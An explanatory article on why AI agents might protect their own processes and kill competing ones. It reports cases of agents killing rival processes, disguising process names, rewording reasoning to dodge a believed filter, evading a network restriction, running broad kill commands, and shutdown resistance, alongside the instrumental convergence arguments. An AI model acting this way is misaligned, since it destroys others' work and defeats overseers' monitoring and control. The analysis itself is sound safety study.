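# Instrumental self-preservation in AI agents: why an agent might kill competing processes to finish a task

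## Agents, processes and goals

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported in 2026 that copies of its model Claude Mythos 5, working on mathematics problems in a shared workspace, had killed each other's processes and tried to protect their own. Killing a process means making the operating system end a running program. In instrumental self-preservation, an agent protects itself in order to finish a task. An agent that is switched off cannot finish its work, so almost any task gives it some reason to stay on. Writers on AI made this argument years before language models could run programs. People disagree about whether it explains what the mathematics agents did. To follow the debate, a reader needs to know how computers run programs, how a language model comes to control a computer, and what "goal" and "self-preservation" mean for software.

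### Processes and permissions

A program is a file of instructions stored on a disk. It becomes a process when the operating system loads it into memory and the processor starts running it. *The Process Abstraction*, a set of university course notes by Casanova, defines a process as "a program in execution" and explains that one program can run as several processes at once. If two agents start the same solver, the computer's list of running programs therefore shows two similar entries, and an agent that kills what looks like a leftover duplicate may be ending another agent's work.

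The operating system divides the processor's time among processes and gives users some control over what runs. Arpaci-Dusseau's textbook chapter *The Abstraction* lists controls that include killing a process, suspending and resuming it, waiting for it to finish, and checking how long it has run. To stop another process, a process has to ask the operating system. On Linux it does this with a system call named *kill*, which takes the target's process ID and a signal number. Some signals let the target save its work before exiting, but SIGKILL ends it without that chance.

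The Linux manual page *kill(2)* lists some special values that matter when several agents share a machine. If the caller gives −1 instead of a process ID, the signal goes to nearly every process the caller has permission to signal, so one careless command can end a lot of other people's work. If the caller gives 0 as the signal number, the system sends nothing but still checks that the target exists and that the caller may signal it, so an agent can use this to find out whether a competing process is still running and whether it has permission to kill that process.

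Permission to end a process depends mostly on user accounts. Each process carries the ID of the account it runs under, and *kill(2)* requires the sender either to be privileged or to have a user ID that matches the target's. (Linux keeps more than one user ID for each process because some programs run with another account's rights. The sender's real or effective ID must equal the target's real or saved ID.) If neither condition holds, the system refuses the request and returns an error. Agents under the same account can therefore end each other's processes, but agents under separate ordinary accounts cannot. An agent with root access, the rights of the machine's administrator, can end almost any process.

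Agents often share an account without anyone having decided that they should. The coding agent Claude Code runs its commands by default as the user who started it, according to makandra's *Claude Code Sandbox*, a guide for developers. If someone starts two such agents on a laptop, each can end the other, as well as the person's own programs. Separate accounts help only if they lack administrator rights. In an experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), agents with separate accounts worked on one server. One of them noted in its reasoning that, since it had root, it could take away the others' administrator rights.

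The operating system decides whether an agent may end a process by comparing user IDs, without considering the command's purpose or whether the machine's owner would approve. So an agent can have the system's permission to end a process even though no human authorised it to.

Engineers can prevent agents from killing each other's processes by running each agent in its own container, an isolated environment on a computer. On Linux, containers can use PID namespaces, which are separate sets of process numbers. According to the manual page *pid_namespaces(7)*, a process can see and signal only the processes in its own namespace and any nested beneath it, and it can never move into an enclosing namespace. An agent therefore has no process number it could use to signal a process in a neighbouring container. A process in the enclosing namespace can still stop those inside, subject to the usual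 permission check, so an operator can shut down every agent without letting the agents stop one another. Running each agent in a virtual machine, which has its own operating-system kernel, separates them more strongly.

### Models, scaffolds and what agents share

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. According to *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), a glossary from the AI model hosting company Hugging Face, it has no memory between calls and no loop, so it answers one prompt and stops. An agent is a model together with the software that lets it act over many steps, called the scaffold or harness. Hugging Face uses "scaffolding" for the instructions and tool descriptions that the model works from and "harness" for the part that runs the loop, but notes that usage varies. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats the two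 words as synonyms, and that broad sense is enough for discussing disputes over processes.

The scaffold sends the model the task, a description of the available tools and a record of the work so far. The model replies with a request in a fixed format, such as a request to list the running programs. The scaffold carries out the request, adds the result to the record and calls the model again. If the list shows an unfamiliar process taking up most of the processor, the model's next request may be a *kill* command with that process's number in it. The model only produces the text of the command. The scaffold, or a command it starts, sends the request to the operating system with its account's permissions. This is why Anthropic says that evaluating an agent means evaluating the scaffold and the model together. Depending on the scaffold, the same text from the same model can lead to a killed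 process, a refused request or a question to the user.

The scaffold usually runs on the shared machine, while the model usually runs on its developer's servers and exchanges text with the scaffold over the network. Killing the scaffold's process stops one run of the agent and loses whatever that run had not saved. It does not harm the model, which may be serving thousands of other agents at the time. The "self" in "self-preservation" can mean either the run or the model, but an agent that guards its process is protecting only one run of one task. Many kills end only a calculation that the agent had started and can start again, so the run continues.

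Scaffolds often check a command before running it, either by asking the user or by consulting a list of forbidden actions. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code distinguishes these permission modes, which decide whether a command runs, from isolation, which limits what a running command can reach. Users can turn off the prompts for unattended work, but the documentation tells them to do so only inside a container, a virtual machine or a similar enclosure. The scaffold applies its permission rules before a tool runs, whereas, according to a University of Vermont guide, the operating system's kernel enforces the built-in sandbox on shell commands, whatever a command attempts.

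Agents on one machine compete for resources. They may write to the same files, and they share processors and memory, so one agent's heavy calculation slows down the others. They may also share a quota that limits how often and how much they can call the model. Anthropic's *Our approach to rate limits for the Claude API* describes per-minute limits on requests, input text and output text, all set for a whole organisation. When the total goes over a limit, further calls fail with an error and a notice of how long to wait. An agent's calls can therefore fail because of agents it has never encountered, even if it has done nothing unusual. The mathematics agents shared files, utilities and quotas.

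Agents competing for scarce resources can do damage without attacking each other. In one of Anthropic's experiments, agents managed job queues for a system of limited capacity and had no other means of coordinating. They set up background programs that requested a slot 30 times a second, and in one run the system received 2.4 million job requests and accepted 117. Developers often give each coding agent its own working directory so that the agents do not overwrite each other's files, but this does not remove the problem. Anthropic's documentation describes such directories as isolating file edits, and the agents still share processes, processors and quota.

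### Final and instrumental goals

Suppose a man sends a friend to buy him new shoes. Getting the shoes is the friend's final goal, the purpose of the errand. Catching the bus into town and reaching the shop before it closes are instrumental goals, worth pursuing only because they help the friend get the shoes. If a neighbour turns up with a suitable pair, the friend no longer has a reason to catch the bus, because an instrumental goal lapses once it stops serving the final one.

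An agent's final goal is normally the task in its instructions, though training may also have given the model aims of its own. "Goal" here means what the agent's behaviour is directed at and does not imply that the agent feels any desire. If the task is to solve a set of problems, then processor time, an unused quota and a process that keeps running are all instrumental, because they help the agent finish. Chin (2026), in *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, gives the example of a chess program whose only purpose is to win, which would still have a reason to avoid being turned off in the middle of a game. More generally, according to the instrumental convergence thesis, many different final goals give agents reasons to pursue the same few instrumental goals, such as staying active and gaining resources.

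Anthropic uses the example of the instruction "buy me new shoes." The request has unstated limits on size, price and how long the errand may take, because the person asking cares about other things besides shoes. A friend who emptied that person's bank account to buy the shoes, or locked other customers out of the shop, would still have satisfied the words of the request. Similarly, an agent can have an instrumental reason to do something without being allowed to do it. Killing a stranger's process may be an effective way to free up a processor but still fall well outside what the user meant.

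### Self-preservation as behaviour

Self-preservation could mean a motive or a pattern of action. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) use the second meaning in *SURVAIVAL*, a test that gives agents decisions about themselves. They say an agent shows self-preservation when it acts to block, delay or undo a step that would shut it down, replace it, restrict it or retrain it, "whatever its reason". They make no claim about intent and record the agent's stated reason separately.

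A model's written reasoning can differ from whatever produced its action, and a model that is only playing the part of a machine that fears death can do real harm once it has tools. What an agent says also does not reliably show what it will do. In 35% of the 1,831 episodes that Zhang and colleagues counted as self-preservation, the agent promised to take the step that its principal (the person or organisation it worked for) needed but never took it, so it would have seemed obedient to anyone reading only the conversation.

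The definition does not specify a motive because different causes can produce the same behavior. An agent might delay its shutdown by ten minutes because it had an unsaved file, because its instructions were both to finish the job and to stop at noon, because training rewarded it for never leaving work half done, or because it in some sense prefers to go on existing. The log would show the same ten-minute delay in every case, so telling the causes apart requires an experiment that changes one condition at a time.

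A behavioural definition can also count harmless conduct as self-preservation. Zhang and colleagues therefore exclude agents that check the facts first or try a legitimate smaller fix, agents that refuse to take part, and agents that do poor work across the whole task. Some cases are still doubtful. One model, Claude Haiku 5.5, handed the decision back to the human in 43% of its self-preservation cases. The researchers scored this as delay because the human had delegated the decision, but they acknowledge that deferring can be reasonable. They also acknowledge that some apparent self-preservation comes from limited ability, as when an agent ends the conversation too early. Because such a test measures what agents do, a high rate of self-preservation may include some innocent behaviour.

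### Rivals, defence and shutdown orders

Reports of agents "fighting for survival" tend to run together three acts that differ in who is threatened and whose authority is at stake.

Killing a rival's process is an act against another agent, and it does not necessarily protect the attacker. The attacker may want the processor time or the quota, which makes the act resource acquisition. It may mistake the process for a leftover copy of its own. It may also be following a human's instructions. Zhang and colleagues include scenarios in which the principal tells an agent to shut down another one, and in those cases the problem is an agent that refuses.

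An agent that defends its own process is preserving itself in the behavioural sense, but the threat may come from another agent that has no authority to stop it. Some of the mathematics agents disguised the names of their new processes so that other agents would not kill them. No human had decided that those processes should stop. Zhang and colleagues would not count this as self-preservation, because they require that shutting down, replacing, restricting or retraining the agent would serve its principal. A wider definition that includes threats to the agent's continuation from any source does count it. Disguising a process from a rival can also hide it from the human operators.

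Shutdown resistance means resisting a human's order to shut down, which sets the agent against someone entitled to stop it. Chin describes tests by the research group Palisade Research in which models rewrote or disabled a script that was about to turn them off. Of the three acts, this one bears most directly on whether people can keep control of AI systems, and it is easy to mistake the other two for it. An agent that kills a competitor's program might still stop at once when its user tells it to, so evidence about one act is at best indirect evidence about another.

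Four explanations compete for all of this behaviour:

- The agent reasons from its goal, working out that it cannot finish the task if a rival or an operator stops it, and acts on that conclusion.
- Training rewarded the model for finishing tasks and getting past obstacles, and it now handles a rival process or a shutdown script as one more obstacle, out of habit.
- The behaviour is a set-up artefact, which a faulty scaffold, unclear instructions or a contrived test produces and which reveals no general tendency of the model.
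- The agent has intrinsic self-preservation, meaning that it values its own continuation beyond any use this has for the task.

Chin favours the first and rejects any survival instinct, but also reports an idea from Palisade's researchers that fits the second. They suggest that training models on mathematics and coding problems, with rewards mainly for the right final answer, teaches them to work around obstacles.

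More than one of these explanations can be true, even of a single incident, partly because they answer different questions. A scaffold error may explain why two agents ended up in the same directory, and a habit from training may explain why they responded by killing processes instead of asking a human for help. That habit might itself be a habit of reasoning from goals. An agent could also value both its task and its own continuation. Repairing the scaffold would have prevented the clash between the mathematics agents, but it would not have changed what the model had learned in training.

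## Killings of competing processes seen in ordinary use

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two configurations of one model released in June, describes the best-documented unplanned case of agents killing each other's processes in a single paragraph. A system card is a developer's report on its tests of a new model. In a few superficially similar incidents from around the same time, it is less clear that the agents were competing with anyone.

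### The mathematics agents

Anthropic's staff use a new model internally before its release, and other models later check most of that traffic for misconduct. For Mythos 5, this monitoring found what Anthropic calls "multiagent turf wars". A group of agents was working independently on some mathematics problems. The scaffold, which Anthropic describes as slightly broken, sometimes accidentally started several of them in the same working directory. These agents shared files, utilities and a limit on how often they could call the model. Many of them killed the agents sharing their directory and tried to prevent other agents from killing them.

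Some agents gave new processes disguised names. Some launched what they called "decoy" processes, presumably to draw attention away from the ones doing the work. Some wrote background scripts that killed duplicate processes. Some changed the wording of their own reasoning, which they called using a "disguised vocabulary".

A disguised name helps a process survive if whoever is killing processes picks them by name from the computer's list of running programs. The background scripts are more worrying than a single kill because they keep killing processes without the model reviewing each case. If two agents in one directory both run such a script, each script can identify the other agent's solver as the duplicate and kill it, so both agents keep losing work until something stops the cycle.

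The disguised names can fairly be called self-defence, since Anthropic says their purpose was to avoid being killed. The killings are harder to explain. The agents may have been competing for processor time and the shared request limit. But their scripts targeted "duplicate" processes, and an engineer who found two copies of a solver running in what looked like a private directory would probably kill one too. Anthropic gives no timeline, so the first killing may have been an attempt to take resources or a clean-up, and the other agents then responded with killings of their own. A clean-up seems at least as likely, because the agents ended up in the same directory by accident and probably weren't told that others would be there.

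Anthropic does not say how many agents took part, how many processes they killed, what their instructions were, whether any of them asked a person for help, or whether they solved the problems. It also does not say whether the agents were doing research work or being evaluated, and the monitored traffic includes both. The case counts as ordinary use only because nobody arranged the conflict, unlike in the experiment where Anthropic deliberately gave three agents conflicting goals.

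### A filter that did not exist

Other agents were killing the processes of the agents that changed their vocabulary. According to Anthropic, these agents wrongly assumed that a guardrail was scanning their extended thinking (the reasoning text a model writes before it acts) for certain keywords and killing their processes when it found them.

The mistake is easy to make because when SIGKILL ends a process, the program that started it can learn which signal arrived, but normally not who sent it. The operating system also sends SIGKILL when memory runs out, so an agent whose calculation disappears has to guess why. A guardrail is a sensible guess for Mythos 5, since a classifier did block its commands for lack of authorisation in other sessions that Anthropic monitored.

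Disguising a process's name helps only against something that reads the list of running programs. Rewording the agent's thoughts helps only against a filter that reads them, because other agents normally have no access to those thoughts. Agents in the same episode therefore seem to have had different ideas about what was opposing them, and some may have changed their minds partway through.

The agents that reworded their reasoning thought they were avoiding a safety filter, which only the people running the system could have put there, so by their own understanding they were evading oversight. That is closer to shutdown resistance than to defence against a rival, even though no human had tried to stop them. The rewording achieved nothing and perhaps did little harm, because there was no filter. If there had been one, the rewording would have been an attempt to defeat it. Rewording could also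 make the agents' reasoning harder for human monitors to search.

On a more innocent reading, an agent that is only solving mathematics problems, and believes that a keyword filter keeps killing its solver, may conclude that the filter is misfiring. People often rephrase and resend a harmless message that their email provider has blocked, and few would call that resisting authority. Whether this reading is right depends largely on whether the agents thought that a person wanted their processes stopped, which is unclear from Anthropic's description. It is also unclear how many agents held the mistaken belief and whether they were the same ones that killed competing processes.

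Anthropic does not treat the episode as very serious. It reports that its monitoring found no "long-horizon strategic oversight evasion" by Mythos 5, and changing wording mid-task is too improvised to count. But Mythos 5 can also work around a control without holding a false belief. In the same traffic, Anthropic found that it got past a real network restriction by disguising the destination of its web requests, after noting in its reasoning that this "could be considered evading the environment's security controls."

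### GPU runs, a hung shell and deleted tasks

In June 2026 a researcher posted that an agent in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, had cancelled the GPU runs of two sibling agents. GPUs, the processors that most AI experiments run on, are often scarce. Many research clusters allot them with a scheduler, a program that lets users cancel their own jobs but not other people's. If one person starts three agents, the scheduler treats them as one user, so each agent can cancel the others' jobs. This is the same shared-account problem that occurs with processes on one machine.

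The most obvious explanation is rivalry, since cancelling a run frees a GPU. But the agent may have taken the runs for stale or failed jobs, or thought that its instructions covered them. If it then started its own job on the freed GPUs, that would suggest competition, while leaving them idle would suggest tidying up. Self-defence is the least supported explanation, since nothing in the story suggests that the siblings threatened the agent. One person's post is weak evidence for any of these explanations.

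The second incident comes from OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), which describes problems with an unreleased model built to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI paused internal access after the model got around restrictions while pursuing its tasks. It then built new safeguards, including a monitor that follows a whole sequence of actions and can pause the session, and tested them by replaying a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity.

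In one of the misses, the model tried to kill every process it had permission to end. Many of its file searches were stuck, and every command it gave to the shell (the program that accepts typed commands) hung, so it issued the broadcast form of the kill command. The command timed out and never ran, so no process died. OpenAI does not say whether the model had tried this in real use, and it notes that a replay can diverge from the original session.

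The best explanation for this case is crude maintenance. OpenAI mentions no other agent, and the stuck searches were the model's own. The command also doesn't look like self-protection. On Linux it doesn't kill the process that issues it, but it would have ended any other job the model was running under the same account, and perhaps part of the model's scaffold. An agent trying to preserve its own run would have had reason to choose a narrower command.

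The command was dangerous to others because it was so broad. *An OpenAI Model Tried `kill -9 -1` When Its Shell Hung*, a commentary by the software developer Schmalbach, mainly argues that the command targeted every process the model had permission to kill, although only the stuck searches were at fault. If another agent had been working under the same account, it would have lost everything it was running to a model that had not noticed it, and this would have looked like an attack to that agent. Schmalbach also notes that OpenAI does not identify the model, say how often such incidents happen, or report what share of misconduct the new safeguards caught.

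In another of the misses, the model noticed that a resource it had been using was gone. It began logging in to its owner's other machines, then tried and failed to log in to those of other OpenAI employees. OpenAI saw no good reason for this. The model didn't kill any processes, but an agent whose process had disappeared would have much the same reason to search, and could come across someone else's work while doing so.

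*Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), an engineer's commentary on the risk report that Anthropic published in August, describes an agent that deleted a large number of tasks while running with its permission prompts switched off and outside the reach of offline monitoring. Anthropic could not establish what the agent had intended, because the logs that would have shown it did not exist. The tasks may have belonged to other agents or may have been finished entries in a queue, so it would be a mistake to count this as a killing of competitors.

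Sometimes an agent interferes with running work because it is confused about who may authorise what. In one session described by Anthropic, a human had told a Mythos 5 agent not to edit a running job. The agent edited it anyway and cited its supervising agent's instruction as approval, although both agents had acknowledged the human's order in their reasoning. Neither agent faced a rival or a threat.

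### What "rare" means in the figures

Anthropic's system card contains a striking number, "less than 0.01% of monitored completions", and it is easy to read it as the rate at which agents kill each other. It counts other things. A completion is one response from the model, and an agent's run can contain hundreds of them. Anthropic gives the figure of less than 0.01% for each of these:

- getting around restrictions in order to do what a user asked
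- reading human instructions as permitting more than they did
- making up security-relevant information, such as a confirmation from the user

The figure is less than 0.001% for scripts that carry out a workaround and then delete themselves. Anthropic gives no percentage for the killings of competing processes, but calls them "very rare" and says it observed one instance.

In that one instance, many agents repeatedly killed competing processes, in a scaffold that put the agents together more than once. An "instance" here means an episode, which could include dozens of killings. It comes from Anthropic's internal traffic before the model's release, so it is weak evidence of how often the same thing happens to customers.

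A low overall rate can also hide a high rate among the agents that have an opportunity to kill a competing process. Most agents probably never share a directory with an unrelated agent, so they have no competitor to kill. If, hypothetically, one run in 1,000 took place in a shared workspace, each of those runs contained exactly one killing, and an average run took 200 completions, killings would make up only one completion in 200,000, or 0.0005%. Measuring the rate in shared workspaces would require counting the agents that shared one and finding what proportion of them killed a competing process. Anthropic's word "many" suggests that the proportion was not small in this episode.

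The monitoring may also miss cases. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi reproduced Anthropic's description of the monitoring as of summer 2026. One monitor reads most internal users' completions in full when they come from the most common agent scaffolds, and samples 5% of others that show signs of tool use. A second monitor reads both prompts and completions for a quarter of the potentially consequential steps in common coding scaffolds. Coverage of some remaining traffic is 0.2% or lower. A further stage discards likely false alarms, and human researchers read about 50 of the surviving cases each week. thezvi notes that this filtering reduces false alarms by a factor of about 185, but also discards most of the true cases of two kinds.

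The monitors look for serious violations of what the user wanted, sabotage, weakened security, and attempts by an agent to make itself or other agents harder to observe. Disguising process names fits the last category well, but ending one unfamiliar process and carrying on working does not clearly fit any of them. If the monitoring is biased, it probably catches elaborate conflicts like that of the mathematics agents more readily than quiet, one-sided killings, which may be more common.

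Groups of agents can also go wrong without the usual measures showing it. In an experiment described in *Anthropic's AI Risk Report*, several Claude agents shared a notebook while searching for training data that would pass monitors but teach a model bad behaviour. One agent had misgivings, decided to stop looking for new methods and wrote this in the notebook. Others read the note and did the same. The automated scores stayed normal, and people found out only after three days, when someone wondered why progress was slow and opened the notebook.

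### The August 2026 Risk Report

In August Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents as the reason, rather than agents killing each other. Anthropic said that its evidence might still support "very low" and that it had raised the rating mainly because it was less certain than before.

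Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists eight ways a misaligned model might contribute to catastrophic harm, such as sabotaging safety research or copying itself to outside computers. Agents killing each other's processes is not one of them. The nearest is a "persistent rogue internal deployment", in which an AI keeps running unnoticed inside the company's own systems. Disguising a process would be a small part of such a deployment, but the mathematics agents disguised processes to finish their problems, and there is no sign that any of them meant to keep running after the task was done.

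The report separates misalignment that Anthropic has reason to think exists from misalignment that it does not know about. The turf wars in the mathematics case, which Anthropic had published in June, are the known kind. One of the report's main claims is that "expected harm from known misalignment is low". Anthropic supports this partly by arguing that the misaligned actions it has seen served the assigned task and were not systematic. thezvi finds the conclusion reasonable for catastrophic harm but worries that Anthropic relies too heavily on that reassurance.

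Some of the mathematics agents' conduct would not count as misaligned under Anthropic's definition. The definition covers anything in a model's processing that could affect its output and that a reasonable, fully informed person would call unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the model's constitution (Anthropic's statement of the values it wants Claude to have). It excludes honest mistakes, such as killing a process that the agent mistook for one of its own leftovers. An agent that disguised its words to get past what it believed was a guardrail has a weaker excuse. Because the definition covers the model's processing, it matters little whether the guardrail existed.

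The cybersecurity incidents involved no rival agents. On July 30 Anthropic disclosed three cases in which Claude models, being tested without their usual cyber safeguards, gained unauthorised access to real computer systems after a misconfigured test environment left the models connected to the internet. The UK AI Security Institute reported another on August 4. Anthropic later wrote that each such incident involved a single Claude instance, that Claude never tried to coordinate with other agents, and that the models' actions, though misaligned, were limited to attempting the exercises they had been given. In some cases the models tried to stop the task.

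The higher rating is therefore not evidence that turf wars had become more common or more serious. Outside reviewers added little on that point. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for the evaluation group METR, worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' abilities were still limited, but they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

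The models pursued their tasks in a similar way in the cybersecurity incidents and the mathematics case. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents partly to the company's own operational security and partly to two faults in the models: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. Both faults could also describe an agent that kills a stranger's process to continue working on a mathematics problem. To check whether a mistaken belief explained one of the attacks, Anthropic edited the transcript to make it clearer that Mythos 5 was not in a simulation. The model acknowledged that real harm was now more likely, but still attacked. The mathematics agents were also mistaken, about who was killing their processes, but they might not have stopped even if someone had told them the truth.

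## The view that almost any goal makes survival and resources useful

The agents' task was to solve mathematics problems, which has nothing to do with staying alive, and Anthropic gives no indication that anyone told them to value their own processes. If the instrumental explanation is right, the task itself gave them a reason to do so. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro worked out this argument in 2007, using a chess-playing robot as the example. People now usually encounter it in later versions by the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the computer scientist Stuart Russell.

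### Omohundro, Bostrom and Russell

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would share certain "drives", tendencies that "will be present unless explicitly counteracted." A robot that judges every action by how much chess it will get to play would count being turned off among the worst outcomes. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a conference talk on the paper, Omohundro predicted that such a robot would try hard to avoid being turned off and would also try to take resources from others. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), a restatement of the argument, adds that if the robot believed someone would keep trying to unplug it, it would have a reason to kill that person, because a goal that mentions only chess gives no negative weight to murder.

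Omohundro thinks the logic is simple. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016) mentions a nine-year-old nephew who explains it to friends, and adults who stood up at lectures, red in the face, to object.

Bostrom (2012) named the instrumental convergence thesis in *The Superintelligent Will* and used it to predict that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue survival and resources, because these help with so many goals. An agent whose goal extends into the future has some reason to survive even if it places no value on survival itself. For this reason Bostrom dislikes the word "drive", which suggests an inner urge. Filing a tax return helps most people avoid trouble that would interfere with their other aims, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it.

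In Scientific American's *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?*, Russell (2016) wrote that a robot whose only directive is to fetch coffee would have a strong incentive to disable its off switch, or even to exterminate anyone who might interfere. In an online argument with other researchers, reproduced as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, Russell made the point using a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of an agent that chooses actions step by step to collect reward. The agent gets reward only for fetching coffee. A human has some probability, however small, of switching the agent off, and the agent has a button that switches off the human. The agent's best plan then includes pressing the button. The same model describes two agents on a shared server if the human is replaced by a rival agent and the button by a kill command.

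For agents on a shared computer, the argument needs five premises:

1. The agent picks its actions by how much they contribute to a goal.
2. The agent is less likely to reach the goal if something stops it.
3. It is more likely to reach the goal if it takes resources that others are using.
4. It can see all this and has the means to act on it.
5. Nothing else it cares about outweighs the gain.

Even without fear or a wish to live, an agent that meets all five conditions has a reason to protect its own process and to kill a competing one if that is the best way to get the resources.

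### Choosing actions for a goal

Drawing on economics, Omohundro expected capable systems to become increasingly single-minded. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis could travel in circles forever, paying for each trip and never ending up better off by their own standards. Anyone who noticed could make money out of them. According to a theorem that Omohundro cites, an agent can avoid this kind of exploitation only by acting as if it maximised the expected value of some utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number for how desirable it is. An AI able to rewrite itself would look for such weaknesses and remove them.

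Bostrom is less sure that an agent would remove its inconsistencies, since doing so takes effort and brings little benefit if the agent does not expect to meet anyone who could exploit them. A consistent agent also need not have a goal as narrow as the chess robot's. The theorem does not restrict what a utility function can reward, so an agent can be perfectly consistent while ranking obedience to shutdown orders above everything else, including its task.

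The argument about competing processes does not depend on the theorem. It requires only an agent that often chooses a step because the step helps with the task. A coding agent seems to meet that condition if it reads an error message, works out that its request quota has run out, and then looks for whatever is using the quota. However, it might have learned this sequence as a routine in training. In that case, training rewarded the steps because they were useful, but their usefulness may play no part in the agent's choice when it later repeats them.

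### What an agent loses when it stops

*The Veto Variable* (2026) treats the loss from an early shutdown as a matter of logic, since an agent must work for an hour to finish a task that takes an hour.

Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook, objected in the exchange with Russell that the robot's reason to survive ends once it has delivered the coffee, and people can then turn it off. Bostrom had considered a similar case, an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep recounting and testing them in case it had made a mistake. Each test would reduce its doubt by less than the one before, but if testing had no downside for the agent, it would have no reason to stop, and it could go on acquiring resources to test with.

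The argument relies heavily on the condition that testing has no downside for the agent. Suppose that success is worth 100 points to the agent and that it is already 99.9% certain it has succeeded. More checking can gain it at most a tenth of a point. If it gives even slight weight to the processor time it takes from others, it will stop. LeCun's objection therefore seems right for agents that count the resources they use as a loss, and their reason to survive ends soon after the task does.

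Even during the task, an agent's reason to keep running varies widely in strength. Losing ten minutes of calculation matters very little with three hours to spare, but just before a deadline it could make the agent fail the whole task. An agent loses nothing by stopping if it has already started a script that can finish the task without it.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Gallow finds no overall bias towards survival or resources as such in agents whose desires are chosen at random, and so doubts that survival is useful for goals in general. *The Veto Variable* replies that an agent loses something by being shut down whenever its goal needs continued operation, however common such goals are. That seems a good reply for agents doing assigned work, which nearly always takes time. But the paper concedes that its argument gives only the direction of the incentive, not its size.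 Without the size, we can't predict what the agent will do.

### Three agents and one quota

Omohundro and Bostrom both expect agents to want more resources, because most goals are easier to reach with more of them. Bostrom adds that the agent has to be able to use the resources, and that they have to be worth what it takes to get them. On a shared computer, the value of extra resources depends heavily on the deadline.

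Suppose three agents share a limit of 100 requests a minute and each needs 4,000 requests to finish its task. The table shows how many requests each remaining agent gets if the agents share the limit equally and one of them removes its rivals at the start.

| Rivals removed | Requests per remaining agent in one hour | Requests per remaining agent in two hours |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 2,000 | 4,000 |
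| One | 3,000 | 6,000 |
| Both | 6,000 | 12,000 |

With one hour, all three agents fail if they share the requests equally. Removing one rival doesn't help, because the two remaining agents get only 3,000 requests each. An agent that removes both rivals has all 6,000 and finishes after 40 minutes. With two hours, all three agents succeed without any killing.

The one-hour agent also has to act early. If the three share equally for half an hour, each makes 1,000 requests, and an agent that then removes both rivals has just enough time to make the 3,000 more it needs. If it waits any longer, killing them cannot save its task. An agent reasoning from its deadline would therefore be most dangerous to the others in the first half of the run, before any of them has visibly failed.

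In general, let *p* be the agent's chance of success if it leaves its rivals alone, *q* its chance if it kills them, *V* the value of the task to it and *C* the expected cost of killing in the same units. Killing pays when:

(*q* − *p*) × *V* > *C*

If an agent values finishing a task at 10, and killing competing processes raises its chance of success from 0 to 90%, the gain is 9 and only a penalty of 9 or more would deter it. If the chance was already 95% and killing them raises it to 99%, the gain is 0.4 and a penalty of 1 is enough to deter the agent, even though it has the same goal and values it just as much.

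*p* should be the agent's chance of finishing under its best peaceful plan, which may be much better than carrying on as before. An agent with one hour could ask its user for a higher limit. If that gave it an 80% chance of finishing, killing would add only ten percentage points, worth 1, and a penalty of 2 would rule it out. The three agents could also agree that two of them will pause while the third runs alone for 40 minutes. Only one task would get done, as after the killings, but the other two agents would keep their work.

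Bostrom warns that knowing an agent's convergent goals does not make its behaviour easy to predict, because it may pursue them in a way nobody has thought of. For example, an agent short of requests has a reason to obtain more, but whether it asks, waits, rewrites its program to need fewer or kills someone else's process depends on the drawbacks of each option.

### Whether the agent can see the connection

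*No coffee if dead*, a short statement of Russell's argument, applies only to an agent with enough "big-picture awareness" to understand that if it is not running, nobody will bring the coffee. Russell's decision process meets this condition because the agent calculates its plan from a model that includes the human, the off switch and the button. An agent whose model left out the human would fetch the coffee and never press the button.

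Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018) makes a general objection to Omohundro. A program built for one problem searches among the moves its designers defined, and its goal has no meaning outside that search space. A chess program, for example, searches board positions. However much computing power it has, it will not find a move that stops somebody from unplugging it, because chess has no such move.

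That objection is strong against treating the chess robot as representative of real chess programs. It is much weaker against a language-model agent with a command line, because the agent can list the running programs and kill one of them. The model was also trained on a great deal of text about what these commands do. An agent that can fix a crashed server almost certainly has the idea that a stopped process produces no results.

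Such an agent can still misread its situation. It may not know that its calls are failing because other agents are using the quota, or it may blame the wrong process. The argument requires only that the agent believe it would gain from killing a process, so a false belief can also lead it to kill one. The mathematics agents acted on a false belief when they reworded their reasoning to protect themselves from a filter that didn't exist.

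Chin points out that the person who builds or deploys an agent controls its goal, the threat to that goal and the agent's opportunity to act. For example, an agent in its own container may detect that a process outside the container is using up the quota but have no way to kill it.

### What could outweigh the gain

Most of the disagreement is about whether the agent has any goals besides its task. LeCun told Russell that people would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a very powerful machine an open-ended objective without safeguards, and compared it to building cars without brakes. Francesca Rossi, another AI researcher in the exchange, said that a coffee robot should know that fetching coffee is not worth killing a human being. Omohundro partly agrees. He says a drive appears unless something counteracts it, and he proposes building cooperative goals into AI systems and surrounding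 the systems with laws, as human societies do with people.

Russell answered that developers give machines the wrong objective all the time. His example was social media, where systems that chose content to maximise clicks did what their designers had specified but caused harm that the objective did not account for. LeCun replied that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier. Russell took this as proof of his point, since a company had given a system that reached billions of people the wrong objective and later had to change it. The change also supports LeCun's more modest claim that people can correct such mistakes. But the work of any process an agent kills before the correction may be lost permanently.

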